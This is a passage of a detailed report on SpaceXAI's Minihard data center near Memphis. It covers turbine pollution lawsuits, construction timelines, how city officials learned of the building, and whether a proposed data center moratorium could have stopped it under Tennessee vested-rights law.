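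In May the NAACP asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrict the turbines before a final ruling. The group argued that 33 of them could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. At the same rate, 69 turbines would emit about 5,200 tons, close to the roughly 5,000 tons cited in Representative Frank Pallone's July letter to Musk. These figures are estimates of potential emissions, not measurements. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, put up her own air monitors. Over four months, they recorded fine-particle pollution above the federal daily standard about a third of the time, but they couldn't measure how much of it came from the turbines.

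In June the Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Scientific American, the department argued that national security and the country's progress in AI would suffer if Colossus 2 lost its power supply. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer backed this in a sworn declaration, saying Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon is also an xAI customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned in a letter that an injunction could disrupt the state's economy.

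These arguments are about what would happen if the turbines stopped, which matters when a court decides whether to issue an injunction. They are much weaker support for the claim that the company didn't need a permit. The national security argument also depends on how much of the electricity goes to Grok, because the campus has other users.

The court rejected the department's attempt to block the suit in October, and the company failed to have it dismissed, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). The case can go forward, but the court has not yet decided whether the turbines were illegal. SpaceXAI did not answer Scientific American's requests for comment. Its July 30 statement presents the removal schedule as part of an effort to limit its effects on nearby communities.

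Residents have filed a separate class action over the noise. An acoustics firm found in March that low-frequency sound from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background noise in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. Scientific American reported that a $7 million sound wall has done little to reduce the noise. The company has since been trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, which Knuhtsen and colleagues say would reduce complaints and house construction workers.

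### What the computers are for

SpaceXAI trains Grok at the Colossus 2 campus, having moved that work from Colossus 1. It also rents out much of its capacity. Under an agreement SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 processors at the two sites. The payments could total more than $40 billion through May 2029.

Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, which holds more than 220,000 processors, so roughly 100,000 of the processors it rents must be at Colossus 2. That is nearly a quarter of the 440,000 or so there in June. Epoch AI also lists Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, as a user of the campus, and ServerNews mentions large deals with Google and Reflection, another AI developer. SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have said whether Minihard will train Grok or serve paying customers.

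The rents help explain the hurry. Anthropic pays about $3,850 per processor per month. At that price, Minihard's 220,000 processors would earn almost $850 million a month. Cleanview, an energy data firm, more cautiously estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $330 million to $400 million a month for a building with 400 MW of servers. On either estimate, the company would lose more revenue from a two-month delay than the $659 million listed on the building permit.

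### Under construction, built or running?

Minihard was under construction when Musk named it on July 29. He was replying to someone who had shared drone footage of the unfinished building, and he wrote about its processors in the future tense. Its later status is harder to establish because the sources disagree about how long the work would take and what counts as finished.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Probable status |
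|---|---|---|
| June 15 | Epoch AI finds the roof half complete | Under construction |
| July 29 | Musk says that Minihard "will have" 220,000 processors | Under construction |
| August 12 | Epoch AI projects completion in late February 2027 | Under construction |
| November 3 | Knuhtsen and colleagues give a construction time of about five months | Structure probably built |
| November 6 | Epoch AI lists the campus at 946 MW, the same as in June | No sign that it is running |
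| Late November | Epoch AI lists the campus at 1,246 MW | Possibly running in part |

SemiAnalysis has consistently been more optimistic than Epoch AI. It told its clients on June 23 that a new building was under construction at Colossus 2. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Minihard to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its structure started to rise in March, which meant around August. They cited this speed as evidence that SpaceX could meet Musk's target of adding 6 to 8 GW of data centers in 2027. But Epoch AI's figures show no new capacity at the campus between June and early November. Five months may be a fair estimate for putting up the structure but much too short for filling it with working computers.

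Around the start of September, Musk replaced several leaders of the data center team with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses after "some civil engineering concerns", according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. It isn't clear whether the concerns involved Minihard. The Information also suggested, in *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, that the new team's approach might slow the expansion.

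The 300 MW increase in late November is the best sign that new machines were running. By Epoch AI's ratios, it corresponds to about 145,000 GB300s, or two-thirds of what Minihard is supposed to hold. But the figure covers the whole campus. Musk plans 330,000 processors for Macrohard, and the prospectus accounts for only 220,000 there, so some of the new machines could be in that older building. Others could be in Gun Range, a newer site in Southaven that Musk expected to open that month. Epoch AI's figures may also lag the start of new machines by weeks.

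Musk expected Minihard to be running by the end of the year. He also forecast about 1.2 million processors at Colossus 2 by then, a total that works only if it includes Minihard's 220,000. His forecasts and announcements need some checking, though. In January he called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but satellite images at the time showed cooling equipment for only about 350 MW. By early December there was apparently still no public confirmation that Minihard was operating. Its structure was probably complete, and some of its computers may have been running.

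### Gun Range and Spam

Musk has since announced two more sites for the campus, both in Southaven. Gun Range, on about 56 acres, is a former training center for police and firefighters. SpaceXAI is putting up two single-story buildings there, where it plans to train AI models. Spam, on about 53 acres, is named after the canned meat a previous occupant stored in its warehouse. The company is converting that warehouse for inference. In early November Musk expected Gun Range to start by the end of that month and Spam in December, according to ServerNews. Knuhtsen and colleagues put Gun Range's construction time at about four months, even less than their figure for Minihard.

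The two sites are supposed to hold about 420,000 GB300s in total, almost twice as many as Minihard. At 1.8 kilowatts per GB300, their servers would need about 760 MW. That would bring the whole campus to more than 2,100 MW for servers, before cooling, while the permanent gas plant will provide about 1,200 MW.

The faster pace has already led to trouble with regulators. In October, Mississippi's environmental department notified MZX Tech that it had begun earthwork and construction before it was covered by the state's stormwater permit for large building sites. The department sought up to $25,000 for each day of violation, or about $6.1 million for three sites, which is less than four hours of Anthropic's rent. The company said it was cooperating.

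## How Memphis officials learned of Minihard

Minihard was well under construction before Musk publicly named it in a post on July 29, 2026. Memphis news outlets had reported the permit application in early March, but xAI had not yet said what the building was for. Council members could therefore have known in the spring that the company was planning something large on Tulane Road, but it is less clear whether anyone told them or was required to.

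### The March permit application

xAI sent its permit documents to the Memphis and Shelby County Division of Planning and Development. The Memphis Business Journal had the story first, according to Teslarati. The Daily Memphian's *XAI files $659 million building permit* (2026) appeared on the afternoon of March 3. Basenor's *xAI Files $659M Permit to Expand Colossus 2 in Memphis* (2026), a post on the news blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories, gives the same day as the filing date.

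Readers learned the building's address, size and cost. They weren't told its purpose, but it wasn't hard to guess. On March 4, *Elon Musk's xAI to Spend $659M on New Memphis Data Center Facility* (Oladimeji, 2026) linked the building to the company's goal of a million GPUs. Two days later Sawyer Merritt, who posts news about Musk's companies, shared the permit on X.

It was a good guess, because xAI's business on Tulane Road was data centers, the parcel is next to one, and offices or ordinary warehouses rarely cost anything like $2,100 a square foot. But the press reports on the application didn't give the number of processors, which largely determines how much electricity and cooling a data center needs.

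Those accounts describe the permit application, but none appears to give the date the division issued the permit or the use written on it. Construction dates help narrow down when it was issued. SemiAnalysis put the start of the structure in March, and Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows the roof of the campus's third building half complete on June 15. Unless the company built without permission, the division must have approved at least the early work by then, and possibly within weeks of the application. The full permit may have come later, since cities often let a builder start on the foundations while staff review the rest.

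### The prospectus and the June hearing

SpaceX filed its prospectus publicly on May 20, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). The passage about adding at least 220,000 processors at Colossus 2 was on page 76 of the 308-page document and did not name a building.

A council member who read that far would have had little reason to connect the passage with the permit, because Macroharder, across the state line, was the newest building the company had announced and so the obvious place for the new processors. Broadband Breakfast said the passage probably referred to Minihard, but not until August, after Musk's post.

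That reading doesn't fit the dates, because Epoch AI estimated that the added capacity was already in place by June 15, when Minihard was an unfinished shell. If the passage described Macroharder, as seems likely, the prospectus gave Memphis no notice of Minihard. At most, a local official could have inferred from it that more construction was likely. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, SpaceX told investors that it was "rapidly constructing AI compute infrastructure".

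On June 9, Sells (2026) reported in *Tensions Between Council and Mayor's Office Emerge in Committee Hearing on xAI* that council members were already demanding clarity on the promised water plant. A hearing on xAI that included the mayor's office was a natural occasion for someone to mention the four-story building going up in Whitehaven. If anyone did, Smiley's later statement that the council didn't know would be false, but nobody appears to have contradicted him publicly.

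### Musk's reply to a drone video

Musk named the building at 6:44 p.m. Memphis time on Wednesday, July 29, according to the timestamp in Basenor's *Minihard, Explained* (2026). The blog's text gives the time as "late Tuesday", a day too early.

Musk was replying to an X user who had posted drone footage of the complex. "To the right is Minihard", he wrote, and described its processors. The reply gave no address, so only the footage showed which building he meant. Basenor treated the location as unconfirmed. Musk might not have mentioned Minihard that day, or at all, if the user hadn't posted the footage.

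Hardiman reported the story in The Daily Memphian about 18 hours later, at 1:11 p.m. on July 30, writing that Musk "appeared to acknowledge" that the company had built a new data center.

Minihard came up in public again on the evening of August 11, before the council met. Merritt posted a clip from a company presentation that showed the building next to Macroharder, according to Basenor's *xAI Builds 'Minihard' Data Center in Tennessee, Adds 220K GB300 GPUs* (2026). By then the company was using the name in its own material but, if Smiley's account is right, had still not told the council anything.

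The post came 20 days before the council meeting, so the "two weeks ago" in Wittenberg's article was several days short. The phrase may be a loose count, or it may be about right if Smiley or the reporter was counting back from when the proposal took shape. The Memphis Flyer reported that the pause first appeared on a council agenda posted late in the week before the meeting, which would be around August 13 or 14. *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (Hardiman, 2026) also dates the proposal to mid-August.

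### Planned, under construction or built

News reports from these weeks disagree about whether Minihard had been built yet. Broadband Breakfast wrote on August 3 that the company was "preparing to construct" it. Word In Black referred on August 25 to "surprise plans for a fourth data center", and Data Center Map listed the address as planned. Hardiman's July 30 headline, however, stated that SpaceXAI "has built" another data center.

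Minihard was partly built when Smiley found out about it, so Wittenberg's account that the company was "already building" is the accurate one. The reports that call it a plan seem to rest on the March application, which was out of date by August. Hardiman's headline may reflect how the building looked from the air, since the builders had six weeks after the June satellite image to close the roof and make the shell look finished. The Memphis Flyer still counted three data centers in operation on August 18, which is consistent with a fourth that had no working computers.

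Council members learned of Minihard after the company had settled its site and size and built much of the structure. This timing matters to the complaint because the council could still have asked for changes if Minihard had been only a plan.

### Smiley's and Pearson's accounts

Smiley made his complaint on August 18, at the committee and council meetings that discussed the pause. He said the community and residents had been as uninformed as the council, and that the council "deserves to be treated with respect" by those pushing the data centers. He also argued that members can't claim to represent people if they aren't doing the job of representatives. Word In Black reported that he said Musk and SpaceXAI had kept elected officials uninformed.

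He doesn't seem to have said which post he saw, or when. It could have been Musk's reply on July 29, Merritt's clip on August 11 or a repost of either, since all of them came before the agenda. In any case, his point was that he heard about a large project in his city the same way as any other user of X.

Smiley had not always sided with the company's critics. At a committee meeting in 2025, Yolanda Cooper-Sutton told xAI's representative, Brent Mayo, that his boss "does not do good business". Smiley cut off her microphone for getting personal, according to the Memphis Flyer. That history makes it harder to dismiss his complaint as coming from a longtime opponent, though he may have had several reasons for changing his position.

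State Representative Justin Pearson had gone further the day before. In a statement quoted by the Memphis Flyer, he welcomed the proposed pause and said that the company had built its latest data center "right under our noses" and "without the knowledge or input" of the people it would affect. Pearson was running for Congress and had long opposed the company's turbines.

His charge is partly right. "Built" was premature, and "without the knowledge" is too strong because the local press had covered the application for months, though xAI had left out the most important fact. "Without the input" is the most accurate part, since the published record shows no sign of a public hearing, community meeting or vote on Minihard before Musk named it.

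### The replies

SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have answered either of them. Its July 30 statement, issued the day after Musk's post, was about removing turbines in Southaven. It also did not respond to repeated requests for comment from Scientific American, whose article covered Minihard only briefly.

The Greater Memphis Chamber asked the council to vote against the proposed pause. It argued that a moratorium would make Memphis less competitive, and it promised to make sure that any additional data centers invest sustainably in the community. As the Memphis Flyer reported it, the statement addressed future projects but not Smiley's complaint. The chamber had announced xAI's first two Memphis sites and assigned staff to look after the company's needs, so it was better placed than almost anyone outside the company to know about a third, but no source shows that it did.

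In September, while facing criticism over the data centers and their water use, Mayor Paul Young said he was focused on securing investment for the city while addressing concerns about the company's operations, according to Black Information Network. He doesn't appear to have said when he learned about Minihard or whether he thought the council should have heard sooner.

### Permit staff

The planning division's staff must have known about the building before Musk's post. They had the application, which described four floors and 312,000 square feet, at least 21 weeks earlier.

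They probably also knew more about its purpose than the public did. Building codes set requirements for exits, fire protection and structural strength according to a building's use, so reviewers normally need to know at least the general category of use. Drawings of the electrical and cooling systems would have made a data center easy to recognize. But this is an inference from how permit review usually works. xAI reportedly had not disclosed the building's function, which may mean that the whole application was vague about it, or only that the public part was.

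The division's staff may not have been able to foresee 220,000 processors, because a reviewer needs to know only that the wiring is safe and the floors can carry the load, and the owner can decide later exactly which machines to install. There is no record of whether anyone in the division told the mayor or a council member that xAI had applied for a $659 million building. Someone there probably noticed the application, since the local press did so at once.

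### The mayor

Young runs the city's side of the government that processed the application, so he could have asked for the details at any time after it arrived. His office was also dealing with the company throughout the spring about the stalled water plant. In June, Young and Doug McGowen, the head of MLGW, heard from SpaceXAI's president about when work on the plant could restart. By then, Minihard's frame was up. That conversation could easily have covered Minihard too, particularly as Musk had blamed the plant's delay on the need to finish Colossus 2 first.

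Young therefore probably knew about the construction before July 29 and could easily have worked out that it was a data center, but this evidence doesn't show that he did. He knew about Colossus 1 before the council did in 2024, but that is evidence of how the company and the city had worked together, not of what anyone told him in 2026.

### The utility

McGowen's remark that MLGW "learned at the same time as everyone else" was about the stalled water plant, so it doesn't show whether the utility knew about Minihard.

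MLGW, the city's utility, was less likely to hear about the building than if a normal customer of that size had built it, because SpaceXAI was generating most of the campus's electricity itself. But MLGW also supplies the city's water and gas, and a new building where people work needs at least an ordinary water connection. The utility would have learned from a request for one that something was being built at 5414 Tulane Road, though probably not what it was.

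Even if utility staff did know, they may not have been free to say so. When xAI came to Memphis in 2024, the MLGW officials it briefed signed nondisclosure agreements, the utility's spokeswoman confirmed to Michigan Public (2024). No source reports a similar agreement for Minihard.

The council may also have lost one way to find out about Minihard because the company did not depend on the grid. MLGW submits its spending to council members for approval. On August 18, the day Smiley complained, a committee dealt with a $5 million request from the utility that included wire purchases, software contracts and new heating and cooling equipment, according to Govly's *Memphis City Council Committee Meetings* (2026). If MLGW had needed to buy equipment to connect a customer as large as Minihard, the item might have reached a council agenda months earlier and given members a reason to ask what it was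 for.

### The council

Nothing public contradicts Smiley's claim that the council did not know, if he meant that nobody from the company or the city had briefed its members. But he was wrong if he meant that they couldn't have known xAI was planning a large new building on Tulane Road, because The Daily Memphian had reported that on March 3. The plan had also been mentioned on X, where he eventually learned about the project.

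Council members don't vote on building permits, so they have little reason to follow them routinely. But this permit was worth $659 million and came from the most controversial company in the city, and the council had voted the previous August to spend part of the tax revenue from that company's equipment in nearby neighborhoods. Any of the 13 members could have asked the planning division in March what xAI was building. One of them may have, but none has said so.

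The officials' surprise is easiest to believe when it concerns the project's size. Before July 29, a careful reader of the news could have predicted another data center beside Macrohard, but not that it would hold as many processors as the 810,000-square-foot warehouse in Southaven. A council member might reasonably have mistaken a 312,000-square-foot building called Minihard for a modest annex.

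Smiley is also the only member who has publicly said how he found out. He spoke for the whole council, and all 13 members voted for the pause at its first reading. Their votes show that they wanted time to write rules, but don't show that they had all been unaware of the building. Council chair Jana Swearengen-Washington, another sponsor, talked about giving the city "time and a voice", and about hiring commitments and job training.

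### Residents

People in Memphis had the same news coverage as the council, and some could also see the 75-foot building from nearby. The X user who filmed it with a drone evidently knew about the construction before Smiley did.

Neighbors who see a building go up still can't tell what will be inside or how much power it will need. There is no sign that SpaceXAI wrote to people around Tulane Road or held a meeting for them, and its record in Southaven doesn't suggest it would have. Krystal Polk, whose home there faces the company's power plant, told Scientific American that xAI never came to her door before building it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, by contrast, had visited her family several times before building its gas plant nearby.

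The day before the council met, supporters of the pause started a petition, *Pass Memphis's Data Center Moratorium Now* (2026), which asked the council to act "before another project moves forward without the community even knowing". This was probably accurate for most residents. People looking for information could find it in a permit record and a few newspaper stories, at least one of them behind a paywall, but these are a poor substitute for mailing residents a notice.

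### Whether anyone had a duty to tell the council

Nobody in the dispute, including Smiley, has cited a law or city rule that required the company, the planning staff or the mayor to notify the council. Smiley complained about a lack of respect and said the city had no regulations on how close data centers can be to schools and neighborhoods, how much noise they can make or what they must invest in the community. Protect Our Aquifer, the local water group, asked the council to adopt minimum standards that would include public notice, which suggests that Memphis didn't already have adequate ones.

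Minihard's zoning explains why no vote made the project public. All of Musk's existing data centers in the area are in industrial districts, according to Hardiman in *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium*. Staff could therefore approve Minihard without a vote, and the company could legally disclose only what the application form required. Musk's silence until July may have been discourteous, but on the available evidence it broke no rules.

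Southaven handled a later SpaceXAI building differently. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) reported that the city's mayor and aldermen voted on September 1 on the design of a "data storage warehouse" at 8425 Tulane Road, the Gun Range site. The planning commission had already approved the plans unanimously, and the city's planning director, Whitney Choat-Cook, described the building as a data storage facility of roughly 660,000 square feet. Elected officials therefore knew its size and general purpose when they voted, as did anyone who followed the meeting.

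Southaven officials would have known about the project even without a design vote, because the city had owned the land and traded it to a SpaceXAI affiliate for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million. But a similar vote in Memphis would have required xAI to describe Minihard publicly before building it, whoever owned the land.

Notice might not have changed the outcome. Only one Southaven alderman, Charlie Hoots, voted against the design. He was worried about the temporary turbines and told The Commercial Appeal that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished". Hoots had received the notice that Smiley wanted but still felt the city lacked control. "Wish we had an ordinance on data centers," he said.

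## The one-year pause proposed in August 2026

Memphis had no ordinance on data centers either. On August 18, three council members proposed that the city stop approving new ones for a year while it wrote rules for them.

### What the ordinance would have stopped

The proposal was for a "temporary moratorium on the acceptance, processing, approval, and issuance" of permits for zoning, land use, building and related infrastructure, according to its title, which 512 Pixels quoted in *Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*. In *Council committee passes data center pause*, Hardiman summarized a copy of the ordinance as blocking building permits and site plans, which show where buildings and equipment will go on a lot.

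"Acceptance" may have been the most important word in the title, because since 2025 Tennessee law has let developers lock in the current rules by filing an application. If the city had paused only its approvals, developers could have kept filing, and the rules Memphis wrote during the year wouldn't have applied to those applicants.

The ordinance defined a data center as a building, campus or other facility "primarily designed for" running computer servers or similar storage, network and telecommunications equipment, the Memphis Flyer reported. The definition also included cooling systems, backup generators, substations and batteries. The word "primarily" would exclude a hospital with a server room. But the definition has no minimum size, so as written it would cover a phone company's small equipment building as well as a 400 MW AI data center. Prince George's County in Maryland limited its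 own two-year pause to "hyperscale" projects, the largest kind, according to Word In Black.

Dries (2026) reported in *City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board* that the city would use the year to add data center rules to the Unified Development Code, which governs zoning and building sites in Memphis and Shelby County. The rules were expected to cover subjects including noise, pollution and the distance between data centers and homes. Published accounts mention no specific limits, such as a maximum noise level or a minimum distance from homes, so council members were voting only for time to write the rules.

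The proposal exempted existing data centers. Wittenberg wrote that the ordinance would not apply to the ones xAI already had, while 512 Pixels described the exemption as covering those "already up and running". Colossus 1 and Macrohard would be exempt under both descriptions. Minihard probably had walls but no working computers in August, so it might be exempt under the first description but not the second.

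### The sponsors and the first reading

The sponsors were Jana Swearengen-Washington, the council chair; JB Smiley Jr., a former chair; and Jerri Green, who was also the Democratic candidate for governor. Some early accounts, including a Memphis Flyer article on August 17, the day before the meeting, name Yolanda Cooper-Sutton instead of Green. The petition *Pass Memphis's Data Center Moratorium Now* gave the same names as the Flyer that day, but it is weak confirmation because it also repeats the Flyer's quotations from State Representative Justin Pearson and may have taken its list from the same article.

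After the meeting, the Flyer listed Green as a sponsor, and Word In Black credited her with helping to write the ordinance. These later accounts are more reliable because their writers knew what had happened at the meeting. Cooper-Sutton, who supported the pause, may have been a sponsor at first and dropped out, or the first list may have been a mistake. It would have been an easy mistake because she had been a vocal opponent of the company since 2024.

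A council committee approved the ordinance on August 18 and sent it to the full council, which met later that afternoon. All 13 members voted for the pause at its first reading. The council was also due to vote at that meeting on how to spend $3.3 million of the company's taxes.

The unanimous vote is limited evidence of the council's views, because a member who had doubts could vote yes and still oppose the ordinance at either of the next two readings. Members also had little time to hear from the public about the details of the measure, which Smiley had proposed because of a lack of notice. On the Monday before the vote, the Flyer could not find out how the ordinance defined a data center, how long the pause would last or how it would affect SpaceXAI's expansion.

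### Whether it could have stopped Minihard

The pause could have affected Minihard only if the building still needed something from the city. The first two readings were two weeks apart, so at that pace the ordinance could have taken effect in mid-September at the earliest. By then xAI's permit application would have been six months old, the building would have been under construction for about as long, and the company would almost certainly have had permission for at least the early work. Neither the ordinance's title nor published accounts of it mention revoking permits or ordering builders to stop.

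The company could also have claimed the exemption for existing data centers. The ordinance's definition includes a "campus", and SpaceXAI could have argued that Minihard was an addition to an existing campus on Tulane Road. The city could have answered that the definition also includes a "building", and that Minihard was a new one. Neither side had to make its argument, because the one-year pause never became law.

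The pause was meant to stop permits that staff could otherwise issue without a council vote, which are mostly for buildings in industrial districts. Industrial zoning alone would therefore not have protected another SpaceXAI building on Minihard's land if the company had applied after the pause began. Hardiman wrote that Musk's existing data centers were in industrial districts and were unlikely to be affected by an ordinance. This is almost certainly right for data centers that already have their permits.

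State law would have protected Minihard much better. A vested property right lets an owner finish a project under the rules that applied when the right began, even if the city changes them later. Tennessee courts used to recognize this right only late in a project. *Vested Property Rights, Development Fees, and Legislative Updates* (Rush, 2025), a training presentation for planning commissions, describes a 1940 case in which Nashville canceled a permit for a controversial filling station and rezoned the land as residential. The Tennessee Supreme Court allowed this because Shell, the developer, had spent no money and done no work since getting the permit. In 2012 an appeals court still required a building permit plus substantial construction or spending.

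These decisions let a project's opponents wait for a permit to become public and then have the council change the zoning before the builder had done much work. The Mercatus Center's *How to Streamline Housing Permitting in Tennessee* calls this a common pattern and the reason the legislature passed the Vested Property Rights Act of 2014. If Memphis had tried to use its pause to stop Minihard, it would have been doing much the same thing the act was meant to prevent.

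The legislature strengthened the law in 2025. Under the change, a vested right for a building permit begins when the developer submits an application that "substantially" complies with local rules, according to a memo to Tennessee's cities by O’Hara (2025), *Defining “Substantial Compliance” for the Purposes of Tennessee Code Annotated § 13-3-413*. The memo's sample definition would allow minor errors but not missing documents or a use that the zoning forbids. Cities are supposed to adopt their own definitions. Rush warns that if a city hasn't, the right may begin with the submission of "any plan, plat, drawing, or sketch".

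The right lasts three years for projects that need only a building permit, according to *Vesting Rights and Periods*, guidance from the University of Tennessee's advisory service for city governments (MTAS). xAI had applied for Minihard's permit by March 3, 2026, so if its application complied, the building would be protected until about March 2029. If Memphis also required a development plan for the site, the protection would last at least three years from the date xAI submitted the plan, as long as the company got its approvals and began preparing the site in that time.

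The wording of the law leaves some doubt about whether submitting an application is enough. The same guidance refers to a permit that the city has "issued" and to the standards in effect on the date of approval. This probably makes no difference for Minihard. The company had applied before the council proposed the pause, had almost certainly received at least some permits, and had built much of a building it valued at $659 million, so it would have a strong claim even under the older test of a permit plus substantial construction.

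MTAS's *Termination of Vesting Rights* lists the few situations in which a city can end a vested right, and a city's own moratorium is not one of them. A city can end the right if the owner broke the terms of the permit or a local ordinance and failed to fix the problem within 90 days, deliberately built something other than what the city approved, or knowingly gave false information that mattered to the approval. It can also end the right if a new state or federal law that it has to enforce rules out the project.

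Only the provision on false information has an obvious connection to the complaints about Minihard, since xAI had not publicly said what the building was for. But leaving something out of a public application is different from lying in it, and nobody appears to have accused the company of lying to the planning division.

Under the law, the vesting period stops running while a city halts development or construction, according to MTAS's *Development Moratorium*. This suggests that legislators thought a moratorium might delay even a protected project, because otherwise the period would not need to stop. But the owner gets the lost time back, so a pause could at most have postponed the work.

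The pause might still have caused Minihard trouble over smaller permits. The title covered "associated infrastructure", and the definition included cooling systems and batteries. If SpaceXAI had not yet applied for permits for the cooling fans it still had to add, planning staff might have refused to accept its applications. The company would have replied that its vested right let it complete the whole project. It would probably have won, but even a short dispute could have been expensive if it kept new computers idle.

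### What supporters expected it to do

Some supporters seem to have expected more from the pause than the ordinance provided. Word In Black reported that Swearengen-Washington said the pause would let the city analyze the environmental impact of the proposed fourth data center. Her quoted remarks did not mention Minihard specifically. She said that the city owed residents "a full review" of noise, environmental effects and the strain on infrastructure.

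The city could have carried out such a review with or without a pause. Published accounts of the ordinance contain no mention of a requirement to study Minihard or a power to delay the building if the results were bad. A study could have helped the council write rules for later projects, but for Minihard it would probably have produced only information and, if the findings were embarrassing, some political pressure.

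Protect Our Aquifer described the limits more accurately, welcoming the pause but saying that it would not "close or reverse" existing facilities. Smiley proposed the ordinance because of Minihard, but it was less likely to stop Minihard than any other new data center in Memphis.

### The case for a pause

The sponsors mainly argued that the city needed time to decide what it wanted from data centers before approving more. Smiley had complained about the lack of rules on noise and distance. Swearengen-Washington also wanted agreements on community benefits, and she called the ordinance a pause rather than a ban.

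Protect Our Aquifer made a similar but sharper argument, calling the pause 12 months to write "the rules that should have existed for over two years". It wanted the council to give voting seats to residents near data centers, alongside experts from several industries, presumably on whatever body drafted the rules. The group also asked SpaceXAI for a detailed schedule and a completion date for the unfinished water recycling plant.

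Pearson's argument was about fairness: "Innovation that requires somebody else's sacrifice is not progress," he said. The turbines at Colossus 1 are good evidence for his view, because the people living nearby had no say in whether the company installed them. They are weaker evidence for this ordinance, which could not have applied to the turbines in Mississippi that power Minihard.

A council can write data center rules without pausing permits first, but developers who expect restrictions would want to file applications before the restrictions take effect. In Nashville that summer, council member Mike Cortese wrote in an email that the city's proposed regulations might take several months to pass, and he called the accompanying moratorium "critical". The proposal required buffers around homes and schools, closed-loop cooling, noise limits, and annual compliance reports.

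This is the best argument for a pause in Tennessee, and the 2025 law makes it stronger. If a developer can keep the old rules for three years by submitting a compliant application, every month a city spends drafting new rules gives other developers time to file. It is also an argument for acting fast, because the Memphis ordinance needed three readings over at least four weeks, and anyone who read about the proposal could file during that time.

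### The case against, and the replies

The Greater Memphis Chamber wanted the council to vote no. It argued that other communities oppose data centers because they lack the power, infrastructure, water or logistics to support them. The chamber said that Memphis had all of these, which put it in a stronger competitive position than ever, and that a pause would give up that advantage at the worst possible time.

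The claim about power is hard to reconcile with SpaceXAI's decision to build its own gas plant rather than wait for the grid. The chamber had a stronger case for the region as a whole, which had a gas pipeline, large industrial buildings and a neighboring state willing to let the turbines run, but some of those advantages belong to Southaven, not Memphis. People in Memphis had objected mainly to pollution, noise and the use of drinking water, and a plentiful water supply doesn't settle who should be allowed to use it.

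Supporters answered that a pause would increase the city's bargaining power. The stalled water plant had already shown the weakness of relying on goodwill. With clear requirements, the city could insist on a binding commitment before issuing a permit. Existing data centers would keep paying taxes during the pause.

How much this is worth depends on whether the company needs to build in Memphis, and on that point the chamber had a better argument than the one it made. SpaceXAI was still expanding in Southaven, where The Daily Memphian described the work as "unperturbed by the political winds blowing to the north". The company puts up buildings in about five months, so a one-year pause would be a long delay. If a pause led it to put its next building across the state line, DeSoto County would get the property taxes, and people in Whitehaven would still live close to the turbines.

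A regional pause would deal with this problem only if it included Mississippi. On the same day as the Memphis vote, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group, called for an 18-month moratorium in Tennessee, Georgia, Florida and the Carolinas, but not in Mississippi.

At the committee meeting, council member Janika White asked whether a moratorium could expose the council and the city to lawsuits or have other "collateral consequences". The week before, a data center developer had sued Nashville over its moratorium.

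### Nashville and the DC Blox lawsuit

Nashville's Metro Council passed its moratorium and its permanent regulations together in July 2026, as Akers (2026) reported in *Metro Council Approves Data Center Regulations, Moratorium*. Both resulted from a dispute over a data center that DC Blox, a developer based in Atlanta, wanted to build next to the Nashville Zoo. The city also moved toward acquiring the property through eminent domain, its power to take private land for public use in return for payment.

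DC BLOX's federal lawsuit claimed that the moratorium and the city's other actions unlawfully targeted the company, Akers reported on August 12 in *DC BLOX Sues Metro Over Data Center Moratorium*. In October a judge "largely" dismissed the suit, Akers wrote in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. The judge also refused to issue a preliminary injunction and gave the company 21 days to clarify some of its claims, according to Byrom (2026) in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*.

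How much the dismissal should reassure other cities depends on why the company lost. The headline summary of Akers, *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX lawsuit against Metro*, in the Nashville Post, calls the opinion "scathing" and says that it found no legal backing for the company's claims. But Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported that the judge dismissed the case partly because the company was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had, and that the dismissal was without prejudice, so the company could try again. A developer with a clearer claim might do better. The case was apparently still active in December, when The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) listed another federal hearing for that week.

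The city's zoning board then considered whether a company that applies before new regulations pass can build under the old ones, which is the question that matters most for Minihard. On December 3 it ruled that DC Blox had no vested right to do so, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026). The board overruled the city's zoning administrator, Joey Hargis, who had decided that the company's earlier application protected it. Hargis said he loved the new ordinance but that "you can't change the rules midstream".

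Bill Herbert, a former zoning administrator who represented the zoo, argued that state law requires an issued building permit, which DC Blox did not have. He added that the city had rejected the company's site plan in June. The company's lawyer answered that DC Blox was claiming a vested right in the use of the land, not in a permit. The board's chair, Ross Pepper, called the state law "weirdly written" but sided with the zoo. The company can appeal to a county court.

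| Possible test for a vested right | Minihard in August 2026 | DC Blox in Nashville |
|---|---|---|
| Application submitted before the new rules | Yes, by March 3 | Yes, though the zoo disputed whether it was valid |
| Building permit issued | Almost certainly for early work | No |
| Substantial construction | Yes | No sign of any |

SpaceXAI's position was much stronger than DC Blox's under any of these tests, so Nashville's success is weak evidence that Memphis could have stopped Minihard. If Memphis had tried, SpaceXAI would probably have had a stronger case in court than DC Blox did. It could also have cited Smiley's public explanation of why he proposed the pause as evidence that the city was targeting the company.

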